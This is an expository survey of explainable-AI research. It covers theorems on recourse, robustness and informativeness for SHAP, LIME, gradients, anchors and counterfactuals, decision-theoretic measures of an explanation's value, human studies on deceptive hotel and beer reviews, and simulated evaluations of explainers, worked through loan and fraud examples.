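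An attribution is recourse-sensitive if it points towards a change that is within the user's reach and achieves their goal, provided such a change exists. Only the direction has to be right, and the definition allows for further restrictions, such as the user being unable to alter their age. An attribution is robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that two people with nearly identical details get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema and colleagues proved that for any reasonable goal there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

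A valley illustrates the reason. Suppose the output is the height of the ground, x², at position x, and the user wants to end up at least 2 units higher but can walk at most 2 units. Anyone to the right of 0.5 must walk right, and anyone to the left of −0.5 must walk left. Between those points, either direction works. Suppose also that every position has a signpost with a positive number for "right" or a negative one for "left". The numbers are negative on one side of the valley and positive on the other, so if they change continuously, they must be zero somewhere in between. A zero gives no direction, although the user there could have gone either way. The only alternative is a sudden jump from "left" to "right", which gives users at almost the same position opposite advice.

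Counterfactuals are recourse-sensitive if they find the nearest change the user can make, so a small difference between two users must sometimes produce a large difference in their explanations. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects every point inside a circle. The shortest way out is straight towards the nearest edge, so two people just either side of the centre have to move in opposite directions.

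Gradient methods can fail in the other way. The same paper describes a checker for profile pictures that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For a rejected picture in which the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero at every pixel, although darkening the background would work. LIME and SHAP also gave useless maps for that picture. They assigned every pixel the same score, and following them would lighten or darken the whole picture without changing the contrast.

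The applicant has no use for robustness, since she needs one change that works for her. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should come first when the two conflict, so their theorem is no reason to withhold counterfactuals from her. It matters to a regulator who insists that similar applicants get similar advice. The paper suggests several ways to satisfy both:

- The lender can give each applicant all the directions that would work, or several of them, because such a set can change gradually even when the single best direction can't.
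- It can explain the model in terms of more abstract features, if the model is linear in those.
- It can use a model whose approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs. Every rejected applicant then has exactly one nearest approved point, and that point shifts smoothly as her details change.

The lending model meets the last condition because it is linear. Adding one squared feature could be enough to break it.

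All these results assume a fixed model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many rejected applicants follow the lender's advice and the lender then refits the model to the new data, the boundary between approval and rejection may move. Advice that was correct when the lender gave it may then fail.

### Which models an explanation excludes

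Both theorems so far concern a specific question, whereas informativeness, as Günther and colleagues define it, concerns the model's behaviour on any other inputs. The prediction class contains the models that the user considers possible and that agree with the known prediction. The explanation class contains the models in the prediction class that would also have the same explanation.

An explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one model from the prediction class. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but trivial, because it removes nothing. Being informative is a stricter condition. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there is some chance that models in the explanation class cannot produce every combination of outputs that models in the prediction class can.

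Gradients of decision trees show the difference between a non-trivial explanation and an informative one. A tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient rules out trees that have a step exactly at the input, so it is non-trivial. But shifting the step slightly in any such tree makes the gradient at the input zero without changing the tree's outputs on the sample, so the gradient is uninformative.

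Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four explainers. In the table below, depth is the number of yes-or-no tests a tree applies before it gives an output.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function, even one with limited steepness; a polynomial | A function with limits on both steepness and curvature; a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients |
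| SHAP | A tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, each using one feature | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | (no such result) | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth; a continuous or differentiable function | A tree with a known maximum depth; a function with a known limit on steepness, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
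| Nearest counterfactual | (no such result) | A tree of any depth; a continuous or differentiable function |

We can check the gradient results on the lending model, whose score rises by 0.1 for each extra £1,000 of income. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000 × income), with income in thousands of pounds, changes no score by more than 0.001, but the slope can then be anything from −0.9 to 1.1, depending on the applicant's exact income. If the model might contain ripples like this, we cannot use its gradient at one point to predict the effect of an extra £10,000. A limit on steepness does not help, because this ripple is never very steep.

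If an applicant knows the slope and a limit on curvature, she can work out a rise in income that is certain to be enough. Suppose she knows that the slope at her income is 0.1 and that it changes by at most 0.005 for each £1,000. If her income rises by d thousand pounds, her score must rise by at least 0.1d − 0.0025d². She needs a rise of 1, which the formula reaches at d = 20. An extra £20,000 is therefore certain to get her the loan, whichever model consistent with these facts the bank uses. Under the actual model £10,000 would be enough, but she can't be sure of that when she knows only a limit on the curvature.

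SHAP depends on more of the model than a gradient does, but a tree of unlimited depth can still defeat it. With one feature, SHAP depends only on the prediction and the model's average output. The tree can produce any required output at each of 100 sample points by giving each point its own very narrow step, then raise or lower its output elsewhere until the average is right. With several features, SHAP also depends on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant's, but a random sample of continuous data almost never contains such inputs.

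Explaining more cases does not help. Günther and colleagues proved that the uninformative explanations in the table remain uninformative for any finite number of inputs (for anchors, as long as their rules do not overlap). Having an honest lender does not help either, because the explanations themselves lack the information.

An explanation can be more informative if the user also knows something about the model. Suppose an applicant learns that she would be approved with an income of £45,000, where her score would be 0.5. From this alone, she can't tell whether any other income would be enough. If the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 for each £1,000, she can work out that she would be approved with any income from £40,000 to £50,000. Similarly, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes within a stated distance.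 Somebody has to verify these guarantees, which may be harder than computing the explanation.

### Informative and useful are different things

In the four-value example, SHAP is informative. A user who knows that the output at 2 is 1 and the SHAP score is 0.5 can work out that the other three outputs add up to 1. That rules out many models, but the user still can't tell whether moving to 3 would help. Günther and colleagues accept this and call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

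A counterfactual that may not be the nearest is uninformative for complicated models because it reveals the model's decision at only one point. Whether this matters depends on the task. The applicant needs only that one point if she can reach it exactly. In practice she might end up earning £45,200 instead of the exact income in the counterfactual, and then she would need to know that the decision holds nearby. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a common type of model built from many decision trees, whose decision changes back almost as soon as one moves away from the counterfactual.

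Anchors are a clearer exception. If a rule has a precision of 95%, someone who uses it to predict the model's output for random inputs that satisfy it will be right 95% of the time. For forward simulation, that could be a large gain over the baseline. The anchor still counts as uninformative for trees of any depth, because the 5% of exceptions could lie anywhere, and every input in a given sample might be one of them. That would be extremely unlikely in a large sample, but the definition depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how probable they are. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to probable conclusions for future work.

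The results in the table also assume that features vary continuously, but many real features, such as age in whole years or the number of missed payments, do not. When inputs often share exact values, the argument against SHAP does not hold in its current form. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid, as long as data can fall in every cell.

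Correlated features cause a different problem. If two features always have the same value, the usual version of SHAP still runs the model on inputs where they differ. The model's outputs on those impossible inputs never affect a real person, but they do affect the scores, which can then be uninformative even on a grid. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for this version of SHAP. They expect a similar result for the version that accounts for correlations, but it would need a different proof.

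### When a proof is enough to reject a method

A practitioner can reject an explainer without testing it if it would give the same explanation for two models that require different answers, and the task demands the right answer for both. Both models must be possible given everything the user knows. The theorems show that such pairs exist for the explainers, questions and model classes they cover, so the practitioner doesn't have to find one. When the score is an average over many cases, a pair proves only that mistakes can happen. Estimating how often they happen requires evidence about the models people actually train.

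The applicant's case meets these conditions if she knows nothing about the model, so a bank should not offer her SHAP scores alone as advice on getting a loan.

If the model ignores age, exact SHAP scores for age are zero for everyone, so a single nonzero SHAP score proves that age affects the model's score somewhere. The auditor can then look for a decision that age changes. This works even for deep trees, where SHAP is formally uninformative. But zeros do not prove that the model ignores age, however many applicants the auditor checks, because the effects of age can cancel out or occur only among people outside the sample.

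The developer looking for a faulty column can tolerate some misleading explanations if the others expose enough faults to justify a day's work. Günther and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A count of the faults found with and without the explainer would be more relevant to the developer's choice than a worst-case theorem, which does not settle it.

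None of the theorems shows whether an explanation would help the loan officer, because the correct answer in that case is a fact about the borrower. Even an explanation that didn't constrain the model's other outputs could help if unusual scores tended to accompany wrong predictions among the bank's applicants. Whether they do depends on the applicants as well as the model.

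## How much an explanation could add to a decision

Before running a trial, a bank can work out how much an explanation could improve the loan officer's decisions, a question the theorems left open. Guo and colleagues compare people's scores with the best score anyone could achieve from the same information.

### The best attainable score

The calculation needs the states, actions, utilities and signals that make up a decision, and also how often each signal occurs together with each state. An ideal decision-maker knows all of this. When she sees a signal v, she works out how likely each state s is and picks the action a with the highest expected utility u. Her average score over all cases is

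R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

R(∅) is her score when she sees nothing about the individual case and has to take the same action every time.

In an invented example, a bank holds suspicious payments for review, and a reviewer decides whether each one is fraudulent. The reviewer's decisions are scored on accuracy. The bank's file records whether the customer has a new phone and whether they have a new address, and the four combinations are equally common.

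| Kind of payment | New phone | New address | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.9 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.1 |

Half of the payments are fraudulent, so R(∅) is 0.5. With both facts, the ideal reviewer calls kinds 1 and 2 fraudulent and kinds 3 and 4 genuine. She is right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so R(X) is 0.8, where X stands for the features. Nobody with only these two facts can do better on average.

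The bank is considering two explanations of its fraud model, each a one-line note. The phone note gives only the phone's status, which separates kinds 1 and 3 from kinds 2 and 4. Fraud has a probability of 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, so someone with nothing but this note can score 0.6. The mismatch note shows whether exactly one of the two facts has changed. It separates kinds 1 and 2 from kinds 3 and 4, which is enough to score 0.8. (The reviewer does not see the model's prediction here, because an accurate prediction would divide the payments just as the mismatch note does.)

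### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values. The theoretic value is

R(X) − R(∅)

which is 0.3 for the fraud reviewer. Neither term mentions the explanation, so the result is the same for every explainer. It measures how much the details of a case matter to the decision. In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, advises checking this value first, because a task on which it is low is a poor place to look for useful explanations.

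The human-complementary value takes account of what people can already do. If H stands for the judgements that people make without help, it is

R(H ∪ X) − R(H)

This is how much the features would add for an ideal decision-maker who already had those judgements. To estimate it, the bank needs people's unaided answers on a set of past cases, but it doesn't need to show anyone an explanation yet.

The behavioural value is the gain real people show when they receive the explanation, so measuring it requires a trial. The shortfall is R(X) minus the score people reach with the explanation.

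The theoretic and complementary values each have two parts. The independent part comes from the information the explanation Z itself contains. The contextual part comes from the remaining information in the features X, which the explanation could only help someone extract. For the theoretic value, the independent part is R(Z) − R(∅) and the contextual part is R(X) − R(Z). The phone note has an independent part of 0.1 and a contextual part of 0.2, while the mismatch note has 0.3 and 0. For the complementary value, the parts are R(H ∪ Z) − R(H) and R(H ∪ X) − R(H ∪ Z), respectively. An ordinary trial cannot separate the two parts of the behavioural value, because participants' scores combine both kinds of help.

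What a reviewer already notices makes a large difference.

| The reviewer already separates | R(H) | Complementary value | Independent part, phone note | Independent part, mismatch note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds 1 and 2 from kinds 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinds 1 and 3 from kinds 2 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

No explainer can help a reviewer who can already tell kinds 1 and 2 from the rest. A reviewer who looks only at the phone could gain up to 0.2. She would learn nothing new from the phone note, but the mismatch note could give her the full 0.2.

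An explanation can still help when its complementary value is zero, because the formula assumes ideal use of people's judgements. Suppose a reviewer reads a risk scale upside down, so she calls kinds 1 and 2 genuine and kinds 3 and 4 fraudulent, and is right 20% of the time. Reversing her answers would make them right 80% of the time, so R(H) is 0.8 and the complementary value is zero. An explanation that made her notice the mistake would raise her accuracy by 0.6, twice the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues accept that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value when people start out below R(∅).

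### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

Most explainers work from the features and the model's prediction, written Ŷ. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that an ideal decision-maker who has both gains nothing from such an explanation:

R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

Showing her the explanation can't change her score. It can't lower the score because she can ignore it, and it can't raise the score because she could already compute the explanation from the features and the prediction and act on it.

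This is a case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if a fixed procedure, which may include random steps, can produce it from the other without further knowledge of the state. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, as a result, every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbling, whatever her prior beliefs and however her decisions are scored. Guo and colleagues assume that the explainer always returns the same explanation for the same case. LIME does not, since it alters its copies of the input at random, but Blackwell's theorem allows for that because the random draws are independent of the borrower.

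By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has the features, because they already know how often each combination of features goes with fraud. A bank trains a model to estimate those frequencies. Proposition 1 therefore gives no more reason to dismiss explanations than to dismiss predictions, and people plainly do better with predictions.

The proposition also requires the person to see everything the explainer uses. If the fraud model uses a customer's full payment history and the reviewer sees only a summary, she can learn something new about the customer from an explanation. If she sees the full history too, an explanation can help only by compensating for her own limits in using that information.

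### How limited people can gain

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited decision-maker. The first is misinformed because she works from a blurred version of the features, and an explanation helps her if it is easier to read than the features. The second has accurate beliefs but chooses erratically. She may be able to tell when to trust the prediction by comparing the explanation with her own understanding of the task.

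Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure the usable information in a signal by how much it improves the predictions of an observer limited to a certain set of methods. An encrypted message may contain an enemy's plans, but it is almost worthless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting it adds no facts but makes it usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a generator that turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can predict. The new information is just noise, so processing a signal helps only if the result is relevant to the question.

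The mismatch note helps a reviewer who can attend to only one fact at a time, much as decryption helps someone who already has the encrypted message. She reaches 0.6 with the phone alone, 0.5 with the address alone, and 0.8 with the note, although both facts were already on her screen.

She also has to know that a mismatch is suspicious. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that without some assumption about people's knowledge of the task, they can learn from an explanation what the model does, but not whether it is right. The paper gives the example of an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explainer highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of characters to the sports category, but cannot judge whether it should.

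A person who knows something about the task can notice when the model relies on something irrelevant or treats a relevant fact as evidence for the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also suggest including the model's track record in the explanation, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. This works even for someone who knows nothing about the task, because the track record is based on the correct answers. Next to each mismatch warning, the bank could print that 80% of such payments have turned out to be fraudulent.

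### Estimating the values from past cases

In practice, users of the framework must estimate from past cases how signals relate to states. Guo and colleagues did this for house sales in Ames, Iowa, where the task was to estimate a sale price. Knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the exterior material cut the ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1), which is the theoretic value. The complementary value was only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9). A linear formula that used the same three facts stood in for people in this calculation, so the 9 points measure how much more those facts could have reduced the formula's error. The figure for real house buyers could be higher or lower.

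Text and images are harder because no two cases are alike. If 200 different reviews are each labelled genuine or fake by a coin toss, an ideal decision-maker that learns from these cases remembers every label and scores 100% on them, even though the text provides no evidence about the labels.

Guo and colleagues prevent this by coarsening, which means treating similar cases as identical. They split the data into a training part and a test part, sort the cases into groups, and find the best action for each group on the training part. If that rule does noticeably worse on the test part (typically by more than one percentage point), the groups are too fine and they try fewer. In the revised method they try between 10 and 100 groups and keep the best-scoring arrangement that passes this check. They also nest the groups, so that all cases in one feature group share the same explanation group and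 prediction. Otherwise the explanation could appear to contain information that the features lack, contrary to Proposition 1.

With the coin-toss reviews, coarsening brings the estimate down from 100% to about 50%, as it should. With real data, it can lower the estimate too much. An algorithm that merged kind 1 with kind 3 and kind 2 with kind 4 would put the fraud reviewer's ceiling at 0.6 instead of 0.8, and a reviewer who saw the full details could then exceed it. Guo and colleagues therefore advise showing participants the coarsened cases, but it is unclear what a coarsened hotel review would look like. When several people have judged the same case, all their answers must also go into the same part of the data, or the memorised labels will pass the test.

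### Deceptive hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two well-known experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes that other workers had written. A linear classifier got 87% of the test reviews right. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

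| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Participants shown only the classifier's prediction had plenty of room to improve. They would have scored 87%, 25 points higher, if they had accepted every prediction. The heatmap raised scores by 10.6 points, and one sentence about the classifier's accuracy raised them by 12.7.

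Lai and Tan's results suggest that the heatmap made people more willing to follow the classifier but did little to help them recognise its mistakes. Participants with the heatmap agreed with 78.7% of the predictions. Someone who agreed with that share at random would have scored 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%, or 71.2%. Participants scored 72.5%, so choosing which predictions to follow added only about 1.3 percentage points. A placebo heatmap, which highlighted randomly chosen words, also raised agreement, to 73.4%. Following the classifier more often helped here because it was far more accurate than the participants, but it would do harm with a classifier that was less accurate than they were.

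The published data did not include the explanations that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues rebuilt them from Lai and Tan's description, including the placebo, which consisted of ten random words from each review. These words contain no information about the classifier, but an ideal reader could still learn something from them about whether the review is genuine. An explanation can therefore have positive independent value without conveying anything about the model, so it makes sense to subtract the placebo's value before crediting the explainer.

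### Beer reviews and the value of confidence

The second experiment was a stricter test. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in earlier studies the AI alone had outperformed people working with it, so people would have done best to follow it blindly. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and gave every assisted group the AI's confidence as well as its prediction. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative.

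The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and unaided participants on 82%. Participants who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence were right on 89%. When they also saw the words that LIME considered most important, they scored 88%. The behavioural value was therefore −1 point, which could easily be due to chance. Highlighting short passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not help significantly either. Explanations also did not improve accuracy beyond showing confidence alone for book reviews or for questions from the American law-school admission test.

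A simple strategy accounts for the 89%. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so it was right on 24 of the other 25. Suppose participants followed the AI when it was more confident and relied on their own reading for the rest. If they were right on 82% of the rest, they would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, which is 89%. An explanation was worth adding only if it improved on what participants could already do with the AI's confidence score.

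The explanations probably failed for some reason other than a lack of room for improvement. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews, so a careful reader could have come close to 100% accuracy. But on the beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis can give only a rough estimate of the ceiling here, because dividing 50 reviews into ten groups leaves five in each.

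### Does the calculation predict who gains?

Bansal's participants beat the AI because they and the AI made different mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more generally that an AI's usefulness as an assistant depends on the joint value of its signal and the person's own, so a more accurate AI isn't necessarily more useful.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the complementary value can be used to pick the more useful model in advance. They asked 421 people to price houses in Ames from six facts, then to revise each guess after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the facts were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so participants could hardly interpret them. One model used all six facts and the other used only the remaining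 four. Both had an average error of about 14%.

The calculated complementary value was 4.6 percentage points for the six-fact model and 2.0 for the four-fact model. Participants' errors fell by 6.2 points with the six-fact model and 6.0 with the four-fact model. The six-fact model had the larger improvement, as calculated, but the difference was much smaller than calculated and the confidence intervals overlapped. Both improvements were larger than the calculated values, which is possible because the calculation starts from the best possible use of people's first guesses, and people do not achieve that.

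The experiment also compared explanations. With the six-fact model, errors fell by 5.96 points when participants saw no explanation and by 5.88 when they saw SHAP scores. Errors fell by 6.94 points in a third group, which saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features through which the prediction added most to what people already knew. To compute these highlights, Guo, Wu and colleagues needed true sale prices and earlier participants' guesses, neither of which ordinary SHAP uses. They call the study a proof of concept because they had deliberately hidden from participants the information that the model then supplied. With the four-fact model, which had less to add, errors fell by only 5.31 points when participants saw the highlights.

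Even when a prediction contains a lot of information, people may not use it. In data from an earlier study of deepfake videos with 5,524 participants, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information, people's unaided judgements about 15%, and their judgements with the AI's help about 30%. In pooled results from such experiments, people working with an AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

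### When the unknown is the model itself

Proposition 1 concerns a known model and an unknown fact about the world, but an auditor doesn't know the model. Suppose the auditor of the lending model knows that it is one of two equally likely models, only one of which uses age. Both reject the applicant. From her application and the rejection, the auditor can only guess which model it is, and is right half the time. The gradient with respect to age is 0.05 for the model that uses age and 0 for the other, so with that explanation the auditor is always right, and R rises from 0.5 to 1. The proposition fails here because the same features and prediction can come with different explanations, and the auditor cannot compute the right one.

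How much an explanation could add changes again if the auditor can run the model on any input. SHAP and LIME use only the results of such runs, so an ideal auditor with unlimited runs could do without them, and their value lies in saving work. Sparse autoencoders use a model's internal activity, which can differ between two models that give identical outputs for every input. If outputs do not settle the auditor's question, such as what data a model learned from, the internal activity may contain information that no number of outputs would reveal.

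Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones, then picked one of the two at random to continue each comment in a test set. The task was to decide from the comment and its continuation whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation listed the one to five most important of a sparse autoencoder's 8,192 features, each with a short description in plain English. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of people.

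The design makes it hard to say what such features would do for a human auditor:

- Qwen3-14B also wrote the descriptions of the features, so it was reading its own words. People might find them less clear.
- The instructions differed by more than the explanation. Only the version with features told Qwen3-14B that it was a model security analyst, which could have changed its answers by itself.
- Guo and colleagues used nested groups here too, so that the text always determined the explanation group. If the two models activate different features on the same text, this credits the text with information that only the autoencoder supplies, and the features then appear to add less than they do.

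A real auditor would also look at more than one continuation. If a judgement based on one continuation were correct 60% of the time, and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 continuations would be correct about 98% of the time. An explanation that looked valuable when the auditor had only one continuation might then add almost nothing.

### Choosing the wrong score

These values depend on the utilities, and a different score can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that letting a fraudulent payment through costs the bank 1 and blocking a genuine one costs 3. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 0.75. The reviewer who separates kinds 1 and 2 from kinds 3 and 4 blocks both kind 1 and kind 2, at an average cost of 0.40 per payment. With the full details, she would let kind 2 through and reduce the cost to 0.35. When her decisions were scored by accuracy,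 no explanation could improve them. With these costs, the phone note would be enough to achieve the full reduction, because it separates kind 1 from kind 2, while the mismatch note would still not help her.

Guo and colleagues' own medical example shows how easy it is to choose the wrong scores. In the 2025 version, a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy scores 0 if it finds disease, −100 if it was unnecessary, and −10 for not taking one, whether or not the patient is ill. Missing a disease therefore scores the same as correctly leaving a healthy patient alone, and the doctor should take a biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 90%. If four equally common groups of patients had the same probabilities as the four kinds of payment, knowing a patient's group would not improve the doctor's expected score, because even a probability of 0.9 only reaches the threshold. But a doctor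 who wanted to avoid missing disease would still find the patient's group useful to know.

The revised version makes the threshold adjustable and estimates the information from chest X-rays. It uses heart trouble in place of the disease and blood tests as the correct answer. Guo and colleagues inferred the doctors' decisions from written radiology reports, but those radiologists were not deciding about biopsies. They may have seen some of what the X-rays appear to add to their judgement and had no reason to write it down.

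When nobody can settle the utilities, Guo and colleagues propose computing the value at every possible threshold and reporting the lowest. This is too strict a measure of a task's potential, because the lowest value would be zero for most realistic tasks. In the example, the probability of fraud never exceeds 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.95 the features never change the decision and their value is zero. A bank would learn more by checking only the thresholds it is prepared to defend.

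The same method is better suited to comparing two explanations. For someone with no other information, the mismatch note does at least as well as the phone note at every threshold, so the phone note is never the better one, whatever the person's utilities. This ranking does not carry over to people with knowledge of their own, as the case of the reviewer with costly false alarms shows.

The score may not capture some reasons for a decision. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender makes her job less secure, and who therefore decides to lend to her. If decisions are scored by repayment, the explanation may have made this one worse, although the officer would say it made the decision better. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover explanations that reveal a badly specified decision problem.

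### What people know that the data leave out

The estimated ceiling also assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond the recorded features. Suppose a different set of payments is fraudulent exactly when the bank's record of a new phone conflicts with what the customer says on a call, and that conflicts occur half the time whatever the record shows. The record alone can't help predict fraud, so the estimated theoretic value is zero and the bank would drop the task at the first check. But a reviewer who has made the call and looks at the record can be right every time. If she tends to overlook that field, an explanation that points it out could raise her accuracy from 50% to 100%.

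The complementary value is meant to account for private knowledge, but it assumes that whatever people know shows up in their judgements. What this reviewer learned from the call would not show up in hers, because the call is no use to her until she checks the record. Yes-or-no answers also hide some of what reviewers know. A reviewer who can tell all four kinds of payment apart gives the same answer for kinds 1 and 2, so the calculation treats her as unable to distinguish them and overstates what an explanation could add. Asking reviewers for probabilities would reduce that error, and recording what customers say on the phone would let the bank include the calls in its estimate.

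## Screening explainers with simulated users

A lender comparing ten explainers could test each one with its loan officers. It would be much cheaper to screen them first with SimEvals (simulated evaluations), in which Chen and colleagues train an algorithm, called the agent, to do the task in place of a person.

### How SimEvals works

The procedure has three steps:

1. The researcher generates pairs of shown information and correct answer. The shown information is everything a participant would see for one question. For the loan officer, it might be an applicant's file, the lending model's prediction and the SHAP scores, and the correct answer would be whether the applicant repaid.
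2. The researcher trains one agent per explainer to predict the correct answer from the shown information. A further agent, for the baseline, trains on pairs without explanations.
3. The researcher tests every agent on new pairs. An explainer's simulated gain is its agent's accuracy minus the baseline agent's.

The agents learn from examples how to interpret an explanation, much as participants do in practice questions. In older simulations, researchers had to write the rule for doing this by hand. For instance, when Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their simulated users applied LIME's linear formula. A hand-written rule can make a useful explainer look useless, which may have happened to SHAP in Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse test.

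### The best explainer changes with the task

Chen and colleagues tried the procedure on three tasks and compared the agents with people. One task, forward simulation, was to predict a model's output for a person in a census dataset. The human results for that task came from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal.

In the second task, counterfactual reasoning, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether the pricing model would price it higher if it were longer. In the third task, they had to decide whether the training data of an income model contained a fault. The fault was that some high earners' missing ages had been replaced with the average age, 38. For each of these two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

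| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
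| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Missing-values fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Missing-values fault | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| Missing-values fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Missing-values fault | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature. Because it is interpretable, its scores describe the GAM itself, while SHAP and LIME explained a different model built from decision trees.

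Only LIME helped with the furniture, and people with SHAP or GAM did no better than guessing. This is because of the price functions. In half of them, the price peaks at a certain length and falls equally on either side. An item 2 units shorter than that length gets the same SHAP score for length as one 2 units longer, although extra length would raise the first item's price and lower the second's. The sign of LIME's weight for length shows directly whether extra length would raise or lower the price.

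With the missing-values fault, the order reversed. SHAP and GAM helped both agents and people, while people with LIME did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's predictions. A jump in the scores at exactly age 38 can reveal the fault, and LIME probably smooths out the jump by fitting a line across a wider range of ages. The 27-point human gain from SHAP is inflated because the baseline group scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Measured from 50%, the gain is 17 points.

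No explainer in the table was best at every task, so a lender cannot assume that a result from one task holds for another. The furniture results also show how much a finding that no explainer fits depends on which ones are tested. The earlier study of data scientists that inspired the missing-values task used only SHAP and GAM. If Chen and colleagues had tested only those two on the furniture task, they would have concluded that no explainer fitted it, even though LIME was available in a standard software library.

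### Why the agents gain from explanations

The baseline agents already receive every feature, and in two of the tasks they also receive the model's prediction. Proposition 1 does not rule out a gain from explanations here, because it assumes a single known model. For the furniture task, Chen and colleagues trained 10,000 models on 10,000 different price functions and took one question from each. Two questions can therefore show the same height, length and price even though one model's predicted price rises with length and the other's falls. An agent can use LIME's weight to distinguish the two cases.

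The study used many models because, with only one, an agent could have learned from its examples at which lengths the price rises and then ignored the explanations. The missing-values task needs many models anyway, because all questions about one model have the same answer.

Forward simulation used a single model, so an agent with enough examples could learn to copy it without explanations. The baseline agent improved from 82.3% after 16 examples to 88.7% after 1,000, but it still did not copy the model fully. The explanations made up for a shortage of examples. The same may be true for people, in which case an officer who works with one model for years will need its explanations less and less, while an auditor who meets a new model every week will keep needing them.

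### When no agent beats the baseline

If no agent beats the baseline agent by a meaningful margin, no candidate method fits the task. The margin has to at least exceed the random variation between agents. After 1,000 furniture examples, the SHAP agent was 4.6 points ahead of the baseline agent, but each figure had a standard error of about 3 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

The margin also can't be the smallest gain worth having among people, because agents' gains can differ in size from people's. LIME raised agents' accuracy on the furniture task by 39 points and people's by 21. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between agents, since small ones may not carry over to people.

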